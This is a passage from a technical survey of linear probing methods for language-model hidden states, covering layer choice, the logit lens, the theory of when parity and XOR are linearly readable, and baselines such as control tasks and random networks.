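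Picking the best layer also inflates its score. If 32 layers were all at chance and were tested on 500 balanced examples, each layer's accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so if the layers' scores were independent, the best would average about 54.6%. Neighbouring layers share most of their hidden state, which makes their scores correlated and the inflation smaller. If every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.5, the best would average about 53.3%.

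Choosing the best layer on test data inflates peak accuracy by an amount that varies a lot. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) puts the inflation between 0.1 and 1.9 points of accuracy, depending on the task, when choosing among twelve layers. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output when chosen on test data but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data.

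### Choosing a layer, or reporting them all

The simplest solution is to plot the accuracy at every layer with its margin of error and say where the plateau begins and ends, which avoids choosing a layer. Researchers who need one layer, for example to build a detector, should choose it on validation data and then score the test set once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of this method, cross-validating a probe at all 32 layers of a model on the training data and taking the earliest layer with the best score, so the evaluation data could not influence the choice.

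Choosing a layer on validation data keeps the choice from inflating the accuracy estimate, but the chosen layer can still change from one data split to another. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model was about to write correct code for each of 444 tasks. It repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of the data, choosing the layer by cross-validation within each training set. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 was chosen 13 times and layer 33 was chosen 8 times. The best layer is therefore more accurately reported as "around layer 30" than as exactly layer 30.

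### Onset, breadth and relative depth

Reblitz-Richardson reports three other measures alongside the peak. The onset is the first layer where accuracy reaches 60%. He divides the onset by the number of layers to get what he calls encoding depth. Breadth is the share of layers with an accuracy of at least 60%.

Consider a made-up curve for a 32-layer model. Accuracy is 50% up to layer 12, then 58%, 66%, 81% and 96% at layers 13 to 16. It stays around 98.5% from layer 17 to layer 29 and ends with 97%, 94% and 90%. The peak could be any of 13 layers, but the other measures are stable once we fix the threshold:

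| Measure | Threshold of 60% | Threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | layer 14 | layer 16 |
| Relative depth of onset | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Breadth | 19 of 32 layers (0.59) | 15 of 32 layers (0.47) |

A low threshold can produce false onsets when the test set is small. One of Reblitz-Richardson's test sets has 80 sentences. A layer at true chance would score 60% or more on it about 5% of the time, so if the 16 layers of his smaller model were independent, at least one would reach 60% about half the time. On his main dataset, the untrained model already averaged 58.6%. With 1,600 test problems, 60% is eight standard errors above chance. A sensible onset rule bases the threshold on the test set and the baselines, and requires two or three consecutive layers above it.

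Relative depth lets us compare models with different numbers of layers, and Csordás and colleagues found some support for this. They trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at about the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a training-free method detected the fewest concepts at 22% to 33% of the depth in all four models, which had between 32 and 64 layers.

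Relative depth depends on conventions such as whether layer 0 is the embedding or the output of the first layer, which changes the value by 0.06 in a 16-layer model. In a companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry measured the relative depth at which concepts finish forming in Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When he used the shallowest region for each concept, depth fell from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.41 in the largest. He concluded that the direction of the trend depends on which region one counts.

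### Telling layers apart when accuracy is near 100%

On OLMo-2 1B, the accuracy of Reblitz-Richardson's main probe averaged about 95% across layers after 4,000 training steps and barely changed over the next 32,000. To find differences that accuracy no longer showed, he added random noise to the test hidden states and increased it until the probe's accuracy fell below 60%, a level he calls the critical noise. A layer with a high critical noise separates the two classes by a wide margin or represents the property in many directions.

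The critical noise was 7 to 15 times as high in late layers as in early ones, largely because hidden states in the late layers were about eight times as large, so the same noise disturbed them less. Rescaling each layer to the same size reduced the ratio to about 2, and the author does not claim that the remaining gap reflects a real difference in robustness. Rescaling also removed most of the apparent changes during training.

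One finding narrowly survived the rescaling. He fine-tuned copies of the model on three collections of text, and probe accuracy ended between 74% and 75% for all three. The copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" had a rescaled critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The 95% interval for its difference from the copy trained on stories ran from 0.01 to 0.91. For arithmetic properties that probes read with near-perfect accuracy, the same test could show which layers separate the classes by the widest margin, provided the researcher rescales the hidden states.

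### Accumulated information and single updates

A probe on the hidden state reads the sum of all layer updates so far. To study what one layer adds, researchers can probe its update, h(ℓ) − h(ℓ−1), instead.

If a model computes a sign at layer 16 and later layers do not change it, a hidden-state probe will score well from layer 16 on, while an update probe will score well mainly at layer 16.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used update probes to find where models represent abstract patterns. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat") and the start of a third. There were six patterns, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. They trained the probe on prompts built from one set of words and tested it on prompts built from a set with no words in common, then swapped the sets. A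 probe that had only learned particular words would fail this test.

In Qwen3-8B, pattern probes were most accurate on updates from middle layers. Over the same range, a probe for the last visible word became less accurate. The team reports similar results for four other models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Each pattern probe had only 120 training prompts, so the broad contrast between middle and outer layers is more trustworthy than the ranking of neighbouring layers.

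A probe can accurately predict a property from a layer's update even when the layer is only copying that property from the hidden state it receives, or erasing it. For example, if the stream holds +1 for positive results and −1 for negative ones, the update that cancels this is −1 for positive results and +1 for negative ones, and a new probe would predict the sign perfectly from it. Applying the weights of the previous layer's hidden-state probe to the update helps to distinguish reinforcement from erasure, because they produce scores in opposite directions.

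### Testing a probe at other layers

A separate probe at each layer shows that a property is decodable there, but the probes may use different directions. Cross-layer transfer tests this by fitting a probe at one layer and applying it unchanged at the others.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, probed hidden states for the values of written numbers from 0 to 999 in ordinary text. Their probe scores each of the 1,000 possible values with a weighted sum of the hidden state, and the weights are constrained to follow sine waves across the values. They held out 100 numbers for validation and another 100 for testing. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a probe fitted at one layer worked well at nearly all the others, but not at the first and last. They also fitted probes to all layers but one and tested them on the missing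 layer. In six models, accuracy was close to 100% at every intermediate layer.

Locally fitted probes also did worst at the first and last layers. The team found that these layers spread a number's value over many features that also carry information about language, while middle layers concentrate it in a small set of features.

If a probe trained at one layer also works at another, both layers represent the property in roughly the same way. This is likely when no layer in between changes the representation, because the residual stream carries it forward. If the transferred probe fails where one trained at that layer succeeds, the direction has probably changed, although a difference in scale can also cause the failure. For example, if hidden states double in size, w·h doubles but the constant b does not, so a yes/no probe's threshold is in the wrong place. These experiments used numbers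 written in the text, but probes may not transfer as well for computed results.

### The logit lens

Models choose the next token by normalising the last hidden state and multiplying it by an output matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to earlier layers:

logits(ℓ) = W · Norm(h(ℓ))

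The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state at each layer. For "52 + 71 =", it shows at which layer "123" becomes the highest-scoring token. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the method on letter-counting questions to find where a model suppresses the correct answer.

The lens is closely related to a linear probe. To decide whether "123" outscores "124", it compares two weighted sums of the hidden state. Normalisation does not change which is higher, because it divides both by the same positive number, and any fixed scaling of the entries can be included in the weights. The lens takes its weights from the model's output layer, while a probe learns them from labelled examples. With enough examples, a trained probe should roughly match or beat the lens, because it could learn the same weights.

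The answer usually appears later in the lens than in a probe, because a middle layer may hold it in directions that a probe can find and the lens cannot. As Barez and colleagues point out, the lens assumes that the hidden state is already in the format the output layer expects. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables, linear probes recovered the answers to simple calculations by layer 5, but the lens converged on them only around layer 8. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the lens's predictions began to match the model's final prediction around the middle of the network.

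The lens is also restricted to tokens the model might write next, so it has no direct readout for the parity of 52 + 71 when the next token is a number. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers can overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. However, *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) argues that success with the lens is stronger evidence than success with a trained probe, which can do well too easily when hidden states have thousands of entries. The lens has no fitted weights, so it cannot overfit the labels.

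The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned linear map for each layer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, training the map to match the model's final output often reveals information at earlier layers than the plain lens does. The tuned lens can still miss much of the information in a hidden state. Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover earlier parts of long numbers from the hidden state at the number's last token. Their probe identified the preceding part 99% of the time, while the tuned lens reached about 50% at best. This gap is unsurprising because the tuned lens is trained to predict what comes next.

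### Do harder concepts appear deeper?

Jin, Yu and colleagues (*Exploring Concept Depth*, 2024) proposed that models process simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. They fitted L2-penalised logistic probes to every layer of nine Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The nine yes/no datasets covered facts, emotions and reasoning. For statements about which country a city is in, accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. For two reasoning datasets, it peaked in the middle layers and then fell. On one of these, StrategyQA, it did not reliably exceed 70%.

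The team also defined two summary points. The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, and the converging point is the last layer where accuracy changes by less than 3%. A curve that starts above 91% cannot have a jumping point. If a curve ends on a plateau, the converging point as defined is the last layer, so the team probably calculated the reported values differently.

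The bigger weakness is how the paper defines difficulty. It classes a dataset as easy if probes do well on it in the early or middle layers, so the finding that easy concepts appear early is partly true by definition. As an independent check, the team measured how accurately three models answered the questions when prompted. The results mostly agree with the classification, with two exceptions. The models averaged 65% on CommonClaim, a dataset of general claims, and 66% on Sarcasm, one of the emotion datasets, which is lower than on two of the three datasets classed as complex. The paper still classes both as easy because probe accuracy levelled off in the early layers on CommonClaim and rose suddenly in the middle layers on Sarcasm.

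Later evidence is mixed. Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder maths problems, or questions with more reasoning steps, shifted the influential layers deeper. They saw no such shift with 20 examples at each level. However, small transformers they trained from scratch on mathematics did use later layers for later steps, so the architecture allows this. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) supports a version of the hypothesis within a single task. On multiple-choice questions, models narrowed their predictions to the valid answer letters in early layers and chose between them in later ones.

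Henry's companion paper reports the average relative depth, across 23 models, at which each of a set of concepts finishes forming. Negation averaged 0.81, slightly deeper than sarcasm (0.79) and deception (0.78), which is hard to explain if concepts form in order of complexity. Results also varied between models, and the median for deception was 0.96, far above its average.

I would treat concept depth as a loose tendency with several possible causes. Properties that individual words reveal are easy to read in early layers, even if they are complex. In arithmetic, Mamidanna and colleagues found that the last token in Llama-3-8B does not need information specific to the other numbers until about layer 15. A late onset at that token may therefore reflect when attention moves information about the numbers there, even for a simple property such as which number is larger.

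## Theory: which properties a linear probe can read, and when

Geometry explains some of the differences between accuracy curves. A weighted sum can detect some properties as soon as the hidden state contains the numbers involved, but it can detect others only after the network has combined those numbers.

### Parity on a number line

Suppose one entry of a vector holds the value of n, for n from 0 to 9, and every other entry is constant. A linear probe on this vector can only predict "odd" on one side of a cut-off and "even" on the other. Even and odd numbers alternate, so no cut-off works well. The best one labels 6 of the 10 numbers correctly, for example with 0 as even and the rest as odd. For the numbers 0 to 999, the best cut-off gets 501 right.

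If the vector has a second entry that is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, a probe that uses only this entry always gets parity right. This entry is a wave that repeats every two numbers, so whether a probe can read parity depends on whether the vectors contain such a wave and how clearly it stands out from the rest of their contents.

### What the Fourier spectrum guarantees

A Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each frequency. Fu and colleagues apply it to the embeddings e(0), e(1), …, e(N−1) of the first N whole numbers:

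F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

The squared length ‖F(ν)‖² is the power at frequency ν. A pattern that repeats every T numbers can have power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T and so on up to (T−1)/T, and Φ_T is the total power at these frequencies. Parity has T = 2, which leaves only one frequency:

F(1/2) = (1/√N) × (e(0) − e(1) + e(2) − … − e(N−1))

This is the sum of the even numbers' embeddings minus the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings. If μ_even and μ_odd are the two averages, then

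Φ_2 = (N/4) × ‖μ_even − μ_odd‖²

So the power at period 2 measures how far apart the average even and the average odd embedding are.

Their Theorem 1 is about predicting n mod T, the remainder after dividing n by T, when T divides N. It has two parts:

- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance.
- For any amount of power C and any margin ε, however small, there are embeddings with Φ_T above C on which no linear classifier has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

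Power at period T is therefore necessary for a successful probe but not sufficient.

The first claim is slightly too strong as worded. Φ_T = 0 means that all the classes have the same average embedding. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from hidden states, proves that this holds if and only if no linear predictor achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Logistic loss is convex, so a logistic regression would set all its weights to zero. But a linear classifier chosen in some other way could still beat chance.

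The circle of digits that Sun and colleagues saw in late layers is an example. If the digits 0 to 9 are evenly spaced around a circle in order, the even digits and the odd digits both average to the centre, so Φ_2 is zero. A line that separates 0 from the other nine digits classifies 6 of the 10 parities correctly, but a fitted logistic probe stays at 50% accuracy.

A ten-way linear probe can still identify every digit on this circle. Although the digit determines the parity, a linear probe cannot read the parity. Researchers who have decoded the last digit of a number therefore still need to probe for parity separately.

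### Why a strong wave may not be enough

The distance between the class averages has to be compared with the spread inside each class. Fu and colleagues use two standard quantities for this, where μ_r is the average of the numbers with remainder r and μ is the overall average:

S_B = (1/T) × Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) × Σ_r Σ_(n in class r) (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ

S_B is the between-class scatter and S_W the within-class scatter. Each is a matrix that holds the variance along every direction of the embedding. The trace of a scatter matrix, written Tr, is its total variance, and the paper proves that

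Tr(S_B) = Φ_T / N

(Elsewhere, the paper inverts this and gives Φ_T as Tr(S_B)/N.) Power at the other nonzero frequencies contributes to the trace of S_W. The spectrum therefore determines how much variance there is between and within classes, but not its direction.

A probe needs a direction v along which the classes differ a lot and vary little internally. The Fisher ratio measures this:

Fisher ratio = max over v of (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

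For parity, Fu and colleagues' bounds on the ratio simplify to

Φ_2 / (N × λ_max) ≤ Fisher ratio ≤ Φ_2 / (N × λ_min)

where λ_max and λ_min are the within-class variances along the noisiest and the quietest direction. If the wave lies along a noisy direction, the ratio can be tiny despite a large Φ_2. An LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) that the team trained had more power at period 10 than a comparable transformer, but probes on it stayed at chance.

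These bounds assume some within-class variance in every direction. That is impossible for 1,000 number tokens represented by vectors with 4,096 entries each, as in Llama-3-8B, unless we first project the vectors onto at most 998 directions.

### A worked example

To prove that power is not sufficient, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with a single entry:

e(n) = A × r + B × m

Here m is the integer quotient and r is the remainder when n is divided by T. With T = 2, N = 10 and A = 1, r is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and m runs from 0 to 4.

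The even numbers average 2B and the odd numbers average 1 + 2B. These averages are 1 apart for any B, so the between-class scatter is always 0.25 and Φ_2 is always 2.5. The within-class scatter is 2B², so each class spreads out as B grows.

| B | Between-class scatter | Within-class scatter | Fisher ratio | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 12.5 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.39 | 90% |
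| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.03 | 60% |

With B = 0.1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.4 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.4, so a cut-off at 0.7 classifies every number correctly. With B = 2, the embedding is r + 2m, which equals n, so accuracy is 60%, as on the number line. The Fisher ratio predicts these accuracies fairly well. If the classes were normally distributed with equal variance, the ratios would give accuracies of about 100%, 88%, 72% and 57%.

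The general proof sorts the embeddings by size. If B is greater than (T−1)A, the remainders cycle along the line as 0, 1, …, T−1. A linear classifier with T classes cuts the line into at most T intervals and assigns one class to each, so within an interval it gets one number right in each full cycle. The cuts add at most T−1 further correct answers, so accuracy on N numbers cannot exceed 1/T + (T−1)/N. The limit is 60% for parity with ten numbers and 10.9% for the last digit of the numbers 0 to 999. Multiplying A and B by 100 would raise the power 10,000-fold without changing the accuracy.

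Real embeddings have many entries, and a probe can use one to cancel the noise in another. Suppose one entry holds n and another holds m, which is n/2 rounded down. A probe on n alone classifies parity with 60% accuracy. The entry m is useless alone, because 2m and 2m + 1 share the same m. But n − 2m is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, so a probe on both entries is perfect. Plotting entries one at a time can therefore miss a property that a probe finds easily.

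### Properties that depend on two numbers

For a computed result, information about both numbers has to reach the same token. The simplest case is a hidden state that is a sum of two parts:

h = f(a) + g(b)

Some states are a sum f(a) + g(b), where f(a) depends only on the first number and g(b) only on the second. Attention produces such a state if it copies information from each number's token with weights that do not depend on the numbers' values. Any linear probe's score on such a state is also a sum, s(a) + t(b), where the probe's constant can be included in either term.

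A linear probe can easily read order and the sign of a − b if a and b each have their own direction, because it can subtract one value from the other. This also works if the layer encodes the logarithm of each number, or any other strictly increasing function, as long as the function is the same for both. The sign of a longer sum such as 52 − 71 + 30 depends on three values instead of two, but it is still a threshold on a weighted sum.

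The parity of a + b is much harder because it is an exclusive-or (XOR), a function that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds (here, that a is odd and that b is odd). To see why no weighted sum gets every case right, take 2 or 3 as the first number and 4 or 5 as the second:

| | b = 4 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 6, even | 7, odd |
| a = 3 | 7, odd | 8, even |

The scores of the two even cases add up to s(2) + s(3) + t(4) + t(5), and so do the scores of the two odd cases. To get all four right, the probe would have to score both odd cases above zero and both even cases at or below zero. The two totals would then differ, so the probe gets at least one case wrong.

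The same argument applies to every block of four pairs formed by choosing one even and one odd value for each number. If half the possible values of each number are odd and all pairs are equally likely, we can divide the whole dataset into such blocks, so no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy. A probe that predicts "odd" unless both numbers are even reaches this limit, if the state clearly encodes the parity of each number.

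A fitted probe should score below the 75% ceiling. In a balanced dataset, the pairs with odd sums contain even and odd values of a equally often, and likewise for b, and the same is true of the pairs with even sums. If the hidden state is a plain sum, the two classes therefore have the same average state. *LEACE* shows that a logistic regression then does no better than a constant, so it will score about 50%, apart from sampling noise. I would treat a held-out accuracy of 65% on a large, balanced test set as evidence that the state is not a plain sum, even though 65% is below the ceiling.

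Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain activity. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the direction of a reward depended on the XOR of two cues. The paper explains that a linear decoder cannot recover this direction from cells that each respond to only one cue, but can do so from cells that combine the cues non-linearly.

The sign of a product is also an XOR, because a × b is negative when exactly one of the numbers is negative. If positive and negative numbers are equally common, the 75% ceiling applies. The parity of a product is different, since a × b is odd only when both numbers are odd. A probe can read that from the sum of two parts by checking whether the count of odd numbers is above 1.5. So the difficulty of parity depends on the operation. (Three products in four are even, so a study would have to balance the classes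 before testing this.)

Operator type is the simplest of the four properties in symbolic arithmetic. Each operator has its own embedding, so a probe at the operator's token can succeed before any layer has run, and a probe at a later token can succeed once attention has copied the operator's identity there. This argument does not determine the earliest layer at which a probe can succeed on word problems without an operator symbol.

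### Predictions for depth

| Property | What must happen first | Earliest point where a probe can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of a written number | The embeddings separate even from odd | Before the first layer |
| Operator symbol | Attention copies it, if the probe is at a later token | Before the first layer at the symbol; after attention elsewhere |
| Order of a and b, sign of a − b | Both values reach one token | After attention |
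| Parity of a × b | Both parities reach one token | After attention |
| Parity of a + b or a − b | Both parities reach one token and the network combines them | After a non-linear step |
| Sign of a × b | Both signs reach one token and the network combines them | After a non-linear step |

If the values reach the last token of "52 - 71 =" in a linear form, a probe there should be able to read the sign of the result at the same layer as its parity or earlier. This is the most useful prediction because both properties involve the same numbers and the same operation, so differences between prompts could not explain a gap between their curves.

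The theory predicts which property becomes readable first, but not how many layers apart the two are. Both steps can happen within one layer, because each layer contains both attention and an MLP. In that case, probes on hidden states saved only at the end of each layer would show the two properties appearing together. Testing the predicted order would also require probing between attention and the MLP.

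In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained very small two-layer transformers on rows of binary cells, where each cell's next value was the parity of the cell and its two neighbours. As expected, linear probes could partly read the neighbours' values after the first layer, but parity accuracy was still at chance. After the second layer, it was 98.4%. Gray also proved that one layer is enough in principle, because attention can bring in the neighbours' values and an MLP with four hidden units can detect the four patterns that have odd parity. The trained model used more depth than it needed, so a late onset in a larger model does not show that the property was hard to compute.

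Where the non-linear step happens also affects when a probe can read the parity of the sum. The MLP at the second number's token could combine the two parities, and attention could then copy the result to the end of the prompt. A probe at the last token would read the parity of the sum as soon as it arrived, with no delay after the sign.

### Non-linear mixing, trained and untrained

The 75% ceiling holds only while the hidden state is a sum of separate parts, and transformers have several ways to break it. Even attention can do so without an MLP. An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer, and each computes its own weighted average of the tokens. The weights depend on the tokens' content, so a head's output is a fraction:

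head output = (part for a + part for b + constant) / (weight on a + weight on b + constant)

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that a single layer without an MLP needs exactly k heads to compute the parity of k bits. So one head cannot compute the parity of two bits, a and b, however many entries its vectors have. The head's output is a fraction with a positive denominator, so comparing it with a threshold is the same as comparing the numerator with the threshold times the denominator. Both of these are sums of one term that depends only on a and one that depends only on b, so the block argument still applies.

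Two heads have different denominators, and this is enough. Write c for the number of odd inputs, which is 0, 1 or 2. Following the pair of fractions in Rajaraman and colleagues' construction, we can choose

score = (4.75 + c) / (c + 1) − 8.75 / (c + 2)

This gives 0.375 for c = 0, −0.042 for c = 1 and 0.063 for c = 2. The score is negative when exactly one number is odd and positive otherwise, so its sign gives the parity of the sum. The margins are small, so noise could easily hide this signal from a probe. But a layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 heads, and we cannot assume that a probe can read parity only after an MLP.

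Mixing can also break the ceiling in a network that has learned nothing. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied an MLP layer with random weights that receives a list of yes/no inputs, few of them "yes" at once. If the layer is wide enough, a linear readout can recover whether any given pair of inputs are both "yes", up to a small error. For two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, the XOR is then a weighted sum:

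XOR(x, y) = x + y − 2 × AND(x, y)

The readout compares two groups of neurons. Each neuron multiplies x and y by random weights, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If only x is 1, the two groups have the same average output, so they cancel. If both inputs are 1, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the first group has the larger average output. Averaging over many neurons removes most of the randomness, and halving the error takes about four times as many neurons.

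The theorem assumes clean inputs of 0 and 1. In a real embedding, parity may be a small component among many others, so I expect the XOR signal in random neurons to be much weaker. Experiments are needed to measure how well a linear probe can read the XOR from an untrained transformer of realistic size.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, extend the concern to almost any property. They use the classical result that a linear readout of enough random non-linear features can approximate a very wide range of functions of the input. In a simulation with two underlying quantities, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide, as well as it did from a trained network.

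They suggest also predicting the network's features from the property, the reverse of what a probe does, and measuring how much of the features' variance the property explains. In the simulation, the two quantities explained about 20% of the variance in wide random networks. At 1,024 units, the two quantities explained 78% in a trained network and 99% in one trained with a strong penalty on large weights, although probes on the two trained networks were equally accurate.

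Parity is only one of many things a hidden state contains, so its share would be small in any language model. To allow for this, Kutluozen and colleagues divide the share by the largest share that any single direction could explain. They warn that a low score does not mean the information is absent, because a network can also represent a property faithfully along a curve.

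## Controlled experiments: random networks, raw inputs and models trained from scratch

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the input and the network's architecture as well as on anything the network has learned. To separate these effects, researchers change one of them, refit the probe and measure how much accuracy remains.

| Control | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Every training example gets a random label | The fitting procedure overfits or leaks test data |
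| Control task | Every word or number gets a random label and keeps it in all examples | The probe memorises individual words or numbers |
| Input-only baseline | The probe reads the raw input, with no network | The input alone gives the property away |
| Random-network baseline | The network keeps its architecture but has untrained, random weights | The input and the architecture are enough without training |

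### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe fitted to shuffled labels should score at chance on held-out examples. If it does better, the data split probably contains a mistake. This test cannot detect memorisation, because "71" may be labelled "odd" in one prompt and "even" in the next, so the probe has no consistent label to memorise.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can only do well on this task by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

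| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising, though the linear probe also memorised a lot. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, switches off random entries during training. It did not reliably help, but shrinking the MLP's hidden layer did.

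Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. The same could happen in a transformer, where the early layers are close to the token embeddings. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of the psychological properties of words, therefore plots selectivity beside the raw scores.

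For the parity of written numbers, a control task would randomly label each integer from 0 to 999 as even or odd and keep that label in every prompt. If the training and test prompts share numbers, a probe on Llama 3's embeddings could memorise the random labels, and selectivity would be close to zero even if the embeddings separate even from odd numbers. If the test numbers are kept out of training, the control probe can only guess and scores about 50%. Selectivity is then the parity probe's accuracy minus about 50 points, so a control task adds little when the data are split by number.

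*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports a similar effect for probes of word sequences. Its training and test sets shared no sequences, so the control probes did worse than always guessing the average and had negative scores. Subtracting these scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For two grammatical properties, selectivity was negative because memorising words was easier than reading the property. This makes selectivity hard to compare between properties.

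*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but criticises the design of control tasks. A control task gives each word a single tag, even a word such as "love" that can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is memorisation and the task does not resemble language. This objection is weaker for written numbers, because 71 is odd in every sentence.

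A random-label control should preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state leads to success on a question. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by identifying the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones for all 50 probes, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

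We could also shuffle the labels for the sign of a subtraction, but only among prompts with the same first number. A probe that uses only the first number would score about 75% on the shuffled labels, as it did on the real ones in the earlier example. A probe that compares the two numbers would score close to 100% on the real labels and still about 75% on the shuffled ones. The 25-point gap measures how much the second number contributes.

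### Baselines without a trained network

The input-only and random-network baselines test whether the property is easy to read without any learning. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) ran both on a small arithmetic task, computing the Collatz map T, which sends an even number n to n/2 and an odd n to 3n + 1. A transformer with six encoder layers and six decoder layers took the base-8 digits of n as input, one token per digit, and output the digits of T(n).

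She fitted logistic regressions to the encoder's final hidden states, averaged over the digits, so the results don't show what each layer encodes. The input-only baseline used one-hot digits, with one entry for each combination of position and digit value, set to 1 if the number has that digit in that position and 0 otherwise. All the probes used integers that were not in the transformer's training set.

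| What the probe reads | n mod 16 | Leading digit of T(n) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot digits, no network | 1.000 | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

Probes trained on random labels scored at chance on every representation, so the fitting procedure was sound. But the perfect score for n mod 16 has nothing to do with training. In base 8, writing d₀ for the last digit and d₁ for the one before it,

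n = d₀ + 8d₁ + 64d₂ + …

The terms from 64 upwards are all multiples of 16, so

n mod 16 = d₀ + 8 × (d₁ mod 2)

A linear classifier on one-hot digits can give each of the 16 classes one point if the last digit matches and another if the parity of the digit before it matches. The correct class gets two points and every other class gets at most one.

The leading digit of T(n) is harder because carries can travel the whole length of the number. In base 8, 169 is 251 and 171 is 253. Tripling each and adding 1 gives 774 and 1002, so changing only the last digit of the input changes the leading digit of the output from 7 to 1.

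The random encoder did much better than one-hot digits on this target, which fits the theory that random non-linear features combine inputs in ways a linear probe can use. Training accounts for only 0.143 of the final 0.995. The raw digits account for 0.607, and random mixing adds 0.245.

After 2,000 training steps, a probe could read the leading digit of the answer from the encoder with 94% accuracy, but the transformer could not produce the full answer for new integers until about step 44,000.

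Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tested what the encoder had learned by freezing it and training a new decoder on top. With 1,000 training integers, the new decoder got 96% of unseen cases right on a trained encoder and 27% on a random one. A model trained from scratch on the same data reached 37%. With 50,000, the decoder on the random encoder passed 99% accuracy sooner than the one on the trained encoder. The trained encoder had seen shorter inputs in this second comparison, and all the runs used one learning rate, so this order may not hold generally.

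Training thus mainly reduced the number of examples needed to use the features. The same pattern appeared with probes. They needed about the same number of labelled integers to read n mod 8 from either encoder. A few hundred were enough to read the leading digit of T(n) from the trained encoder, but probes on the random encoder were less accurate at every number tried. Plotting probe accuracy against the number of training examples can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one more clearly than a single score.

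### What the baselines mean for parity

In base 10, as in base 8, the last digit alone determines whether a number is even. A probe on one-hot digits can classify every number correctly by giving odd last digits a weight of +1 and even ones −1. The earlier probe on the value of n itself barely beat chance, so the probe's accuracy depends on the input format.

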